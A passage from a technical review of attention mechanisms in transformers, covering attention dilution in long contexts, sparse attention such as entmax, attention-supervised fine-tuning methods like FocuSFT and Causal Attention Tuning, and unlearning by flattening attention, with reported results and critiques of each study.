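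Training on short texts does little to teach the head the wider gap, because once the relevant token's weight reaches 0.96, the cross-entropy gradient on its score is only 0.04. A margin loss can stop widening the gap at a much lower weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the relevant token can reach a margin of 3 with as little as 2% of the attention. A trainer can raise the margin, but too large a margin can hurt performance on new data.

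Veličković and colleagues measured the effect in a network with one attention head. They trained it to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger ones. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The attention weights spread more evenly across the items as the sets grew.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reports that accuracy and the share of attention on the target fell sharply as the context grew. Briefly training the model on each new input kept that share higher and improved accuracy. The paper concludes that diluted attention is the main cause of these failures, although this training could also help in other ways.

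The obvious remedy is to divide the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, which widens every gap between them. Veličković and colleagues chose the temperature based on the entropy of each set of weights. Without retraining, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gain was small partly because the head sometimes gave its highest score to the wrong item, and a lower temperature usually makes that mistake worse.

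An experiment in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates the two problems using the card game SET, in which certain combinations of three cards form a set. The model had to say whether any two cards on the table would complete a set with a card in hand. Attention layers trained on tables of 8 cards were right 72.0% of the time on tables of 364. Multiplying their attention scores by 8 raised this to 99.7% without further training. The layers had learned to rank the pairs of cards correctly, but the softmax had spread attention too evenly across them.

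In the task of finding the largest item, ordinary softmax networks had a different problem. Their scores were off by a few thousandths of the range of values, which didn't matter among 16 items but was enough to put the wrong item first among thousands. Sharpening can't correct this, because it only gives the wrong item more attention. Mohsenvand redesigned the layer to compare items directly, and it found the largest item in at least 99.95% of sets with up to 16,384 items. A loss with relevance labels can also improve the ranking, unlike a change of temperature.

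### Giving irrelevant tokens exactly zero

Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so a million irrelevant tokens can outweigh a relevant one. Vasylenko and colleagues replace it with entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly 0. In the version they tested, the weight is

aᵢ = max(0, sᵢ/2 − τ)²

where sᵢ is the attention score and τ is a threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Any token whose score is below 2τ gets nothing.

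For example, suppose four tokens have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Entmax gives them 0.74, 0.13, 0.13 and 0. Adding 100 tokens with a score of 0 lowers the top weight to 0.06 under softmax but leaves it at 0.74 under entmax.

Vasylenko and colleagues prove that if the scores stay bounded, the ratio of softmax attention's entropy to its maximum, log n, approaches 1 as the number of tokens, n, grows. Entmax can avoid this only if the number of tokens above the threshold grows more slowly than the text. It may also exclude tokens that the model needs, because the highest score in a longer text tends to be higher by chance alone, which raises the threshold. The researchers' modified version, ASEntmax, therefore rescales the scores according to the text's length, with settings that each head learns for itself.

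The table compares this method with plain entmax, softmax and a scaled softmax whose attention scores also grow with the length of the text. In the recall task, small models trained on texts of 64 tokens had to match queries to stored keys and values. The hidden-fact tests used language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Results are percentages of correct answers.

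| Test | Softmax | Scaled softmax | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 256 times the training length | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Recall, 1,024 times the training length | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Simple hidden fact, 16,000 tokens | 0.8 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 97.4 |
| Harder hidden fact, 8,000 tokens | 0.0 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 25.4 |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax in the first test and barely better in the third, so exact zeros alone were not enough. Most of the benefit came from combining them with the learned scaling. But when copying sequences 64 times as long as those in training, ASEntmax scored 86.6%, about the same as softmax (85.5%) and below scaled softmax (95.8%). On sorting, every method failed completely at eight times the training length.

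These models used their attention function from the start of training, whereas attention supervision usually starts with a finished softmax model. An entmax head would also need a different attention loss, because cross-entropy is infinite when a relevant token has a weight of 0.

### FocuSFT

*FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve attention during fine-tuning without relevance labels or an attention loss. The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning on long texts teaches a model little about using them, because so much attention goes to the sink that the content hardly affects the training signal.

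The method has two levels. At each training step, the inner level adds temporary low-rank adapters to 10 of the model's 28 layers and trains them briefly to predict the reply in the current example. The adapters change the feed-forward parts of those layers, which process each position separately, so they affect attention only indirectly. The outer level then trains the model itself on the same reply with the adapters in place. The next step discards these adapters and starts with new ones.

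During training, the method also lets tokens in the prompt and in tool results attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The first token is then no longer the only one that every token can attend to, which removes one reason for it to become an attention sink.

Pei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 conversations and measured attention from the replies in one sample of 4,096 tokens. With ordinary fine-tuning, 13.5% of that attention went to content, meaning the prompts and tool results, and 30.1% went to the first five tokens, the attention sink. With FocuSFT, the shares were 41.4% and 0.06%. Nearly all the attention that the sink lost went to content, but the measurement covers all content, relevant or not. It was also taken during training, when tokens could attend in both directions. The finished model uses ordinary one-way attention, so its shares may differ.

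The main test was BABILong, which hides facts in long stories. The researchers also tried each half of the method separately.

| Training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Two-level training only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

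The two-level training accounts for most of the gain. Pei and colleagues credit the two-way attention with removing the sink, but on its own it lowered accuracy. If they are right, the loss of the sink, which is the most visible change in attention, explains little of the improvement. Separate attention figures for the two-level training and the two-way attention would help to settle this, but they give none. The inner level also learns from the same reply that the outer level then trains on, so it may help for reasons that have little to do with attention.

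The gains were largest when the model had to combine facts. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 19% to 31% on questions that needed two facts and from 37% to 67% on questions about the order of events. On questions that needed a single fact, it fell from 57% to 52%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In another test at that length, which asks for the most common words in a text, the score rose from 72.9% to 81.1%.

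Pei and colleagues' results are better evidence for moving attention to content than for concentrating it. They describe their method as sharpening attention, but taking weight from a large spike at the first token and spreading it over the prompt usually raises entropy.

### Sharp attention without better answers

Attention often becomes sharper as a model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked a one-layer transformer as it learned a simple mathematical mapping. When the model solved one row of the mapping, the entropy of two heads fell, and both had learned to attend to the inputs for that row. On a hard version of the task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions in every head.

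Sharpening attention without a target doesn't have the same effect. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on artificial data, such as sequences of balanced brackets. This raised accuracy on a later retrieval task from 10% to 98%. The models had sharp attention patterns, and copying only the sharpest heads into a new model preserved the benefit or even increased it. Training models with a penalty that simply made attention sharper didn't produce the same improvement, and the researchers conclude that the precise patterns matter.

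Attention can also become very sharp when a model is failing. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial g from examples. Each prompt gave pairs of x and g(x), then a new x, and the model had to predict g(x). The coefficients in training were between −1 and 1. On new straight lines with coefficients in that range, the mean squared error was 0.000009. It rose to 0.62 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3, and to 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. Ordinary regression solves all these problems exactly.

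The researchers also kept the examples in the training range and moved only the new x outside it. The gap between the two highest scores in the first layer grew. When x ranged from −9 to 9, the effective context size fell to about 1.8, meaning that first-layer heads used about two tokens each on average, even though the whole prompt was available.

Attention can become sharper without any new information about which examples matter. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so a longer query widens every gap between scores. In the first worked example, where "her" attended mostly to "Ada", tripling the scores would raise the weight on "Ada" from 0.76 to 0.995 without changing the ranking. Real models normalise their vectors, which limits this effect, but the measurements show that attention still became more concentrated.

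The researchers then made attention flatter by dividing the scores by a temperature above 1, but this didn't help. With coefficients from −10 to 10, a temperature of 2 raised the error from 27 to 30, and completely even attention raised it to 41. Models trained with flatter attention from the start also failed outside the training range, with an error of 30. Models that used entmax or another sparse function failed there too, with errors of 28 and 33.

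These tests don't rule out concentration as a cause of some failures, because Naim and colleagues measured it while moving the new x but tested the flatter attention while changing the coefficients. But concentration can't be the whole explanation, since a network with no attention failed in the same way, with an error of 42. Building the right calculation into the model did help. When a transformer supplied features and a standard regression formula fitted them to the examples, the error was 0.08.

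### Flattening attention to make a model forget

Flatter attention can help remove knowledge from a model. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with a model that has memorised facts or texts it should no longer reproduce. They make a frozen copy and divide all its attention scores by a temperature above 1, such as 2.3. In the "Ada" example, a temperature of 2.3 would lower the top weight from 0.76 to 0.47.

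The flattened copy becomes much less certain about factual words, such as names, but is still fairly good at predicting words such as "is" and "the". The original model then learns to match the copy's next-word probabilities on the material it should forget, while a second loss keeps its predictions on other material close to what they were. Only the copy's attention is flattened directly, so the trained model may learn to imitate the copy's output without flattening its own attention.

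One test used questions about 200 fictional authors that the model had memorised. After the model was trained to forget 20 of them, its forgetting score rose from 3 to 78 out of 100. Its score for general usefulness, which included knowledge of the other authors, fell only from 76 to 73. Some other methods reduced this score to 0.

The costs were higher when the model had to forget real people it had learned about in its original training:

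| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting score | 36.8 | 79.6 |
| Knowledge of comparable people | 61.4 | 55.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| Word problems in mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.5 | 68.8 |

Performance in mathematics fell by almost 7 points, a substantial drop, although the paper describes the general loss of ability as minimal. Mathematics may have suffered because solving a word problem requires the model to pick out exact numbers from earlier text, which flattened attention makes harder. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

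Forgetting was also uneven. On a collection of books, the score for reproducing passages word for word fell from 99.7 to 5.3, and the score for answering questions about them fell from 47.1 to 28.6. Both ended below the scores of a model that had never trained on those books, which were 14.4 and 30.3. On news articles, the model kept much of the knowledge even though it could no longer recite the text. Its word-for-word score fell from 57.9 to 8.8, but its question-answering score fell only from 64.4 to 46.8, compared with 32.8 for a model that hadn't trained on the articles.

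Flattening only layers 6 to 8 of the copy worked almost as well as flattening every layer. This suggests that recalling a memorised fact depends on precise attention in a few early layers, even though the fact isn't in the prompt. Changing the attention of such layers to improve a model's document reading could therefore also affect its recall of memorised facts.

### One segment or several

Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on only a fixed number of its inputs, however many it receives. Finding the largest number in a list is sharp, while computing the average is not. Concentrated attention suits finding the largest number, provided it falls on the right one. A single head computing the average would do best with equal weights, which have the highest possible entropy.

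Even a lookup may need more than one token. Veličković and colleagues found that their temperature rule didn't work when they applied it directly to an already trained language model on tasks with decimal numbers. The model often splits such a number into several tokens, so a head that concentrates on one token misses the rest of the number.

Sharpening can also make a head lose one of two facts. Suppose a two-step question depends on two records, and a head gives them scores of 5 and 4.5. Considering only those two records, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Multiplying the scores by 4 changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, so the head passes on much less of the second record. An attention loss with a target of 0.5 for each record would instead push the weights toward equality. Separate heads could also each attend sharply to one record, and later layers could combine their outputs.

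Counting is harder, because attention weights always sum to 1. In one of Mohsenvand's examples from SET, four pairs of cards completed a set, and a softmax head gave each about a quarter of its attention. If all four pairs have the same value vector, their weighted average is the same as if one matching pair had received all the attention. The head's output can show that a match exists but not how many there are, however sharp or flat its attention is. Mohsenvand's layer keeps that number by counting the tied pairs separately.

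## Whether the gains carry over to new data

Training data contain coincidences. For example, the passage with the answer might also tend to be the one with the most dates. A model can then do well by looking for dates, but it will fail on new data where the answer is in a passage with fewer dates. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that how people collect fine-tuning data can tie the task to many such incidental properties, which the trained model then reproduces where they don't belong. When a coincidence and a real reason predict the right answer equally well, fine-tuning only on outputs can't separate them, but a relevance label can because it marks only the real reason.

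The hope is that a model trained to attend to the true reasons will rely less on coincidences and do better on new data. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026), which trains attention through rewards, makes the related argument that optimising output tokens can make a model overfit to particular wordings that scored well, and that optimising attention instead protects against this.

Whether the hope comes true depends on what "new data" means.

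| Test | Example | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same task | Unseen questions from the same dataset | The model learned the task better, possibly with the help of the coincidence |
| The same task without the coincidence | Questions whose answer is in a passage with few dates | The model relies less on the coincidence |
| A different task | Summarising a contract | The model learned something general |

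Only the last two are out-of-distribution tests. A second dataset for the same task falls somewhere in between, since nobody knows exactly which coincidences it shares with the first. *ER-Test* (2022), a framework for testing models trained with human explanations, therefore adds two stricter kinds of test to unseen datasets: contrast sets, which make small edits to existing examples, and functional tests, which check one particular skill. It reports out-of-distribution gains even when people had marked only a few examples. (Transfer to longer texts is a separate problem, because attention spreads out as a text grows.)

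### Human explanations for BERT

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, the standard dataset for this task, a model can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, which is a well-known flaw.

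Annotators had explained the answers in the training set. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", one wrote that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. This explanation marks the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". The researchers split the target attention equally among the marked words, then averaged this target with a second one based on words that annotators had highlighted directly. They used squared error to train the attention from the opening marker in BERT's last layer to match the average. BERT uses this marker's vector for its decision. They tried each of the layer's 12 heads in turn and kept the best three.

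A control model was trained with shuffled labels, using the same loss and the same target values but assigning those values to random words. If an attention loss helps only because it constrains the model, shuffled labels should help too. The scores are percentages of correct answers. Those for ordinary training and real labels are averages over 25 training runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
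|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis, so it comes closest to removing the coincidence. The gain on SNLI-hard was 0.79 points, about twice the 0.40 on SNLI as a whole. The gain was similar, at 0.88 points, on MNLI, which has the same task with other kinds of text. On HANS, whose pairs defeat common shortcuts based on sentence structure, the gain was larger but no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no gain on ANLI, which people wrote to be hard for models, but both versions of BERT scored about as well there as random guessing among three answers.

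On every test for which Stacey and colleagues report results with shuffled labels, training attention on those labels did worse than using no attention loss, so the content of the labels mattered.

When the researchers supervised all 12 heads, the share of attention on the premise (including the marker after it) rose from 23% to 51%. They suggest that this shift helped on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading. But in the control, they shuffled the labels separately within each sentence, so the premise kept its full share of the target. Moving attention to the premise was therefore not enough to produce the gain.

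However, shuffling the labels changes which kinds of words get attention. With the real labels, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, and the share on punctuation fell from 14% to 8%. A simple program could produce similar labels by marking every noun and verb. Training on those labels would show how much of the gain depends on people explaining their answers.

The gain was also smaller for DeBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, whose accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%. Stacey and colleagues note that DeBERTa had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the attention loss removed about 4% of BERT's errors and only 1% of DeBERTa's.

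A comparison with LIREx, an earlier method, also supports training attention in particular. LIREx generates explanations as text and uses them to choose the answer. An adapted version with four times as many parameters as BERT gained 1.02 points on SNLI, more than attention supervision did, but lost 0.85 on new data from MNLI. Attention supervision used much the same human explanations and improved performance on new data.

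### Causal Attention Tuning

Han and colleagues tested the idea on newer language models in 2025 with Causal Attention Tuning (CAT). To make the labels, an assistant model follows handwritten examples and links words to the earlier words they depend on. Since a model predicts each token from the position before it, the label for a word applies one position earlier.

The attention loss uses a single set of weights, averaged over every head in every layer. At each labelled position, C is the average weight on the linked tokens and N is the average weight on all the other visible tokens. The loss is

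Σ max(0, α − C/N)

where α is the margin. Han and colleagues mostly set α between 0.05 and 0.35, so the linked tokens can satisfy the loss with less attention than the average of the others. This makes sense because that average includes the sink. Suppose a position can attend to 100 tokens, the sink takes 0.80 of the attention, and every other token gets about 0.002. If four of these are linked tokens, C is 0.002, N is about 0.010, and the ratio is about 0.2. With α = 0.3, the loss reaches 0 once each linked token has a weight of about 0.003, half as much again as an ordinary word.

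The attention loss is a weak constraint, and averaging it across heads makes it weaker, since a few heads can satisfy it for all the rest. In MuDAF, applying a loss to every head made training collapse. Han and colleagues also reduce the weight of the attention loss by a factor of about 2.7 after each pass through the data, so it acts mostly at the start of training.

To test whether CAT protects against coincidences, they built a dataset called the Spurious Token Game. Each example lists eight attributes of an invented person, with values such as "Smoking: 2", and the model must predict whether that person's cancer risk is high or low. The risk is high if

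1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise

is at least 7.2. Two attributes, such as room size, are irrelevant. The other three are coincidences. In the training data, the value for yellow fingers is always 1.5 times the value for smoking, clothing size equals weight, and hormones are half of exercise (all rounded down).

Take someone with 8 for smoking, 5 for weight and 4 for exercise. The formula gives 9.1, so the risk is high. This person has 12 for yellow fingers, 5 for clothing size and 2 for hormones, and

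0.8 × yellow fingers + 0.7 × clothing size − 2 × hormones

also gives 9.1. Apart from rounding, the two formulas agree on every training example, so the next-token loss gives a model almost no reason to prefer the true one. In the out-of-distribution test, the three coincidental attributes take random values. If they are now 2, 9 and 7, the second formula gives −6.1 and the wrong answer.

The table shows percent accuracy on this test for ordinary fine-tuning and for CAT. The first three columns of results differ in the number of training examples. The harder version has 14 variables, and its answers are numbers from 0 to 100.

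| Model | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, all parameters | 53.5 → 63.8 | 60.8 → 66.3 | 65.3 → 77.0 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, adapters | 59.3 → 65.5 | 56.8 → 63.5 | 61.5 → 69.5 | 5.9 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all parameters | 53.5 → 62.5 | 79.0 → 79.0 | 79.8 → 83.3 | 25.4 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, adapters | 78.5 → 78.5 | 82.0 → 88.0 | 82.0 → 84.3 | 38.7 → 46.1 |
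| Llama-3.1 8B, adapters | 86.3 → 89.0 | 64.5 → 90.5 | 88.3 → 89.3 | 49.6 → 58.5 |

The paper's headline result is Llama's rise from 64.5% to 90.5%, but the gain is that large mainly because ordinary fine-tuning did unusually badly with 800 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.3% with 400 examples, 64.5% with 800 and 88.3% with 1,600. At the other two sizes, CAT gained 2.8 points and 1 point, which could easily be chance with 400 test questions. Han and colleagues take the dip as a sign that more data can strengthen a coincidental correlation, but they used a single random seed throughout, so it could also be one unlucky run. Qwen's gain also varied widely between setups. Its score rose from 25.4% to 55.9% in one, but by only 7.4 points when they trained it with adapters.

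The whole table is better evidence than either headline result. CAT did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons and equally well in the other two. Its average gain was 7.6 points on this test, where the coincidences were gone, and 4.0 on new examples that kept them. If CAT only taught the model the task better, there would be no obvious reason for the gain to be larger without the coincidences.

The comparison favours CAT somewhat. For the easier version, Han and colleagues searched over several values of α, a setting that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, and they list no separate validation data for choosing it. They also report no control with shuffled labels. In this game, the labels reveal most of the solution because they identify the three attributes that matter. A trainer who knows which attributes matter could also delete clothing size from the training data or give it random values.

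### Smaller gains in arithmetic

Real tasks rarely come with a list of the coincidences in their data. Han and colleagues also trained the models on school-level questions, mostly in arithmetic. They then tested the models trained on GSM8K, an arithmetic dataset, on three other arithmetic datasets. Accuracy rose in 13 of these 15 tests, by up to 4.9 points. It fell by 1.94 points for Qwen with adapters on ASDiv and by 0.49 points for TinyLlama with adapters on MAWPS.

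The average gain over the 15 transfers was 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 when the models were tested on the dataset they had trained on. The Spurious Token Game showed the reverse pattern. CAT seems to have made the models slightly better at such questions in general, and nothing in these results suggests that it stopped them from relying on a coincidence in the training data. Some of the gains also mean little. The largest raised TinyLlama's accuracy on four-option science questions from 14% to 21%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

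Better labels made little difference. When GPT-4o replaced the cheaper assistant model on one arithmetic dataset, average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction, while the cost of labelling a million tokens rose from about $0.15 to $18. The cheaper labels may already have been good enough, or it may matter little in arithmetic exactly which words the labels pick out. Training on shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations.

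In the Spurious Token Game, accuracy rose with the margin α up to a point and then fell, both with and without the coincidences. Han and colleagues think that too large a margin disrupts the attention patterns from the model's original training. The best value varied between models and tasks, and they leave finding it to future work. They lacked the resources to test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

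They also warn that someone could deliberately write the examples for the assistant so that the labels play down the effects of belonging to a marginalised group, or present a coincidence as a cause. In their game, labelling clothing size instead of weight would fit the training data equally well, and the attention loss would then strengthen the mistake that CAT is meant to prevent.

### Selecting the right sentence and the misleading one

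Human labels have also made models easier to mislead. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied models in which a BERT-based selector picks sentences from a passage and a BERT-based predictor answers from those sentences alone. They trained some selectors only through the predictor's answers, and others also on human labels showing which sentences hold the evidence.

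The test passages included an added sentence that resembled the question but left the correct answer unchanged. If the question was where Super Bowl 50 took place, for example, the passage might also include the sentence "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." The training data contained no such sentences.

On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, training the selector on human marks raised the F1 between the selected sentences and the human-marked ones from 15.8 to 36.1 on ordinary passages. But the selector trained on marks also picked the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the selector trained without them. The next table shows the answer scores before and after the insertion. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

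| Dataset | Selector trained without marks | Selector trained with marks |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

On all three datasets, the marks gave the model a clear lead on ordinary passages, but inserting one sentence eliminated that lead. Testing only on new examples of the same task would not have revealed this problem.

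The likely reason is that in ordinary passages, the marked sentence is usually the one that most resembles the question. A selector can learn to match the marks by picking the sentence most like the question, and the inserted sentence is designed to resemble the question. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences, which don't resemble it, lowered the scores by only 1 or 2 points.

Chen and colleagues found a partial remedy. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, accuracy with the misleading sentence present then rose from 81.4% to 86.1%, and the selector picked the right sentence while avoiding the misleading one in 64% of cases, up from 11%. On MultiRC, accuracy rose by 2 points. It's surprising that training with random sentences helped so much against sentences written to mislead.

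These models select text instead of weighting it. If the selector misses a sentence, the predictor never receives it, whereas a model with one badly trained attention head can still read the sentence through other heads. The same failure might be milder under an attention loss. But the researchers also trained an ordinary BERT, which reads the whole passage, to predict the marks as an extra task, and it became no more robust. The inserted sentence lowered its FEVER score by 14.8 points with the marks and 12.8 without. On MultiRC and SQuAD, the drops with and without the marks differed by less than 2 points.

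### What the labels rule out

The labels in the Spurious Token Game leave out exactly the attributes that mislead the model in the test. Chen and colleagues' marks couldn't exclude the misleading sentences, because the training passages didn't contain any. This difference probably matters more than the choice of loss, because labels can only teach a model to ignore a coincidence that appears in the training data and that the labels leave out.

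Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, makes a similar argument about two kinds of misleading text, irrelevant facts and false hints about the answer. In one example, Sara has 5 apples and buys 7 more. A model trained in the ordinary way answers 15 instead of 12 after reading that her brother has 3 oranges, and 42 after reading that the answer is 42. Training on arithmetic problems with both kinds of text inserted and the correct answers kept raised accuracy on problems with such insertions from 60.0% to 70.6%. Training on only one kind protected well against that kind and less well against the other.

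According to Arpit, methods that intervene on attention have mostly dealt with irrelevant text, which leaves models vulnerable to hints. The Spurious Token Game doesn't include hints either. It has an attribute for yellow fingers, which are associated with smoking, a cause of the risk, but it has no attribute that depends on the risk itself, such as a note that a doctor has ordered a scan. A model trained with CAT might ignore the yellow fingers and still follow such a note.

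Labels can also include the coincidence. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one head of BERT to attend to the words that annotators had marked in hateful and offensive posts. The overlap with the human marks rose from 0.13 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy went only from 69.0% to 69.6%. A known coincidence in this task is that hateful posts often name an ethnic or religious group, so classifiers learn to distrust any post that names one. The researchers measured how well each model ranked posts, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect:

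| Posts to tell apart | Ordinary BERT | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts that name a group from toxic ones that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| Toxic posts that name a group from harmless ones that don't | 0.757 | 0.835 |
| Toxic from harmless posts, when both name a group | 0.762 | 0.714 |

The coincidence makes the second comparison easier and the first harder. With the attention loss, results barely improved on the first comparison, improved a lot on the second, and got worse on the third. The model may well have come to rely more on group names. Annotators may have marked these names as part of the attack, and Eilertsen and colleagues applied the attention loss only to offensive and hateful posts, so the loss never covered harmless posts that name a group.

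### Gains without more reliance on the labelled words

Even when a model does better on new data, the gain may not come from using the right reasons. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews and tested them on reviews from other sources. They trained some classifiers with a loss that pushed the last layer's attention toward marked words. For others, they used a loss that compared the marks with a measure that tracks attention through all the layers, and they forced this loss close to its minimum. The table gives average F1 over 15 runs.

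| Test set | No attention loss | Loss on last layer | Forced match through all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (as in training) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Full film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDB | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Applying the loss to the last layer improved results on all four new test sets but not on the original one, which is the hoped-for pattern. But other measures of how much the classifier relied on the marked words barely changed, and when the researchers forced it to rely on these words more, it did worse on every test set.

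Ferreira and colleagues explain the gain differently. Without the attention loss, some runs did very badly on new data, and the loss made such runs rarer. On full film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. If so, the gain would be hard to detect with a single seed, as in the CAT experiments, and easy to mistake for something else. The labels' content may still matter, since shuffling the labels hurt performance in Stacey and colleagues' experiments. The forced version may also have failed because the marked words leave out context the classifier needs, such as a "not" earlier in the sentence.

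### Larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the CAT experiments on a larger model, with several seeds or with shuffled labels. The closest recent test is *Attend to Evidence*, which used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models wrote several answers to each question, and training made the correct ones more likely. An extra loss moved attention within the image towards boxes around the evidence.

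The researchers tested the models without boxes on 11 benchmarks, which covered small details in photographs, geometry, logic puzzles and hallucination, meaning answers that the image doesn't support. All three models scored higher on every benchmark than they did after the same training without the attention loss, by 2.5 to 3.1 points on average. Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning, by contrast, made models worse on tasks they hadn't trained on, possibly because it trained each model on a single dataset with a single format. None of the 11 benchmarks removes a known coincidence, though, so the models may only have become better at finding things in images.

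This work includes a modern version of the shuffled-label control. The scores are averages over three of the benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Boxes around the evidence | 81.8 |
| Half of the boxes slightly displaced | 81.2 |
| No attention loss | 79.6 |
| Boxes around the evidence, also applied to wrong answers | 78.4 |
| Boxes in places that don't overlap the evidence | 76.3 |
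| Boxes in random places | 76.2 |

Random boxes lowered the model's score by 3.4 points, a much larger drop than shuffled labels caused in BERT, while small errors in the boxes did little harm. Correct boxes also hurt the model when the training loss covered wrong answers as well. The researchers suggest that examples of attention from a wrong answer to the right evidence can mislead the model.

The mix of labels also affected which benchmarks improved. Models trained only on questions with one evidence region did well at finding small details. But they scored 78.9 on science and mathematics questions, which often need several regions, while the model with no attention loss scored 80.2. Training only on questions with several regions gave 80.7, and an equal mix of the two gave 81.3.

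## Whether the model uses what it has been taught to attend to

Training can move a model's attention to the right passage without making the answer depend on that passage. Ferreira and colleagues' film-review classifiers did better on new data after attention training, yet other measures of how much they relied on the marked words barely changed. To find out whether a model uses a passage, a researcher has to remove or change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

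### Attention without use

A token with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing to a head's output, however much attention it gets. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens. Token A is in the relevant passage and has the value vector (0.1, 0), while token B is in a distractor and has (0, 5). An attention loss trains the head to attend to A.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output of the head |
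|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.05, 2.5) |
| Partway | 0.90 | 0.10 | (0.09, 0.5) |
| After training | 0.99 | 0.01 | (0.099, 0.05) |

Partway through training, the head gives the relevant passage (A) nine times as much attention as the distractor (B), but still passes on over five times as much from B. By the end, A contributes more than B, but both contributions are so small that the training has in effect switched the head off. That might improve the answers, since less of the distractor gets through, but the model would be using the relevant passage hardly more than before.

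Value vectors in real models vary widely in length, which matters because a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of what each token contributes after the head has transformed it. By this measure, BERT's special marker tokens mattered much less than earlier studies of the weights had suggested. It also gave reasonable word alignments in a translation model. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens that get little attention can have very large value vectors.

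Attention sinks are the clearest case of a model attending to a token without using it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its attention on one token, it can output exactly zero only if that token's value vector is zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets the first token's value to zero in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention, and concludes that the value had carried no useful content there. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

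A model can also use a passage that the answer position hardly attends to, because an earlier layer has already copied the information elsewhere, as in the chains that Allchin's small transformers solved.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

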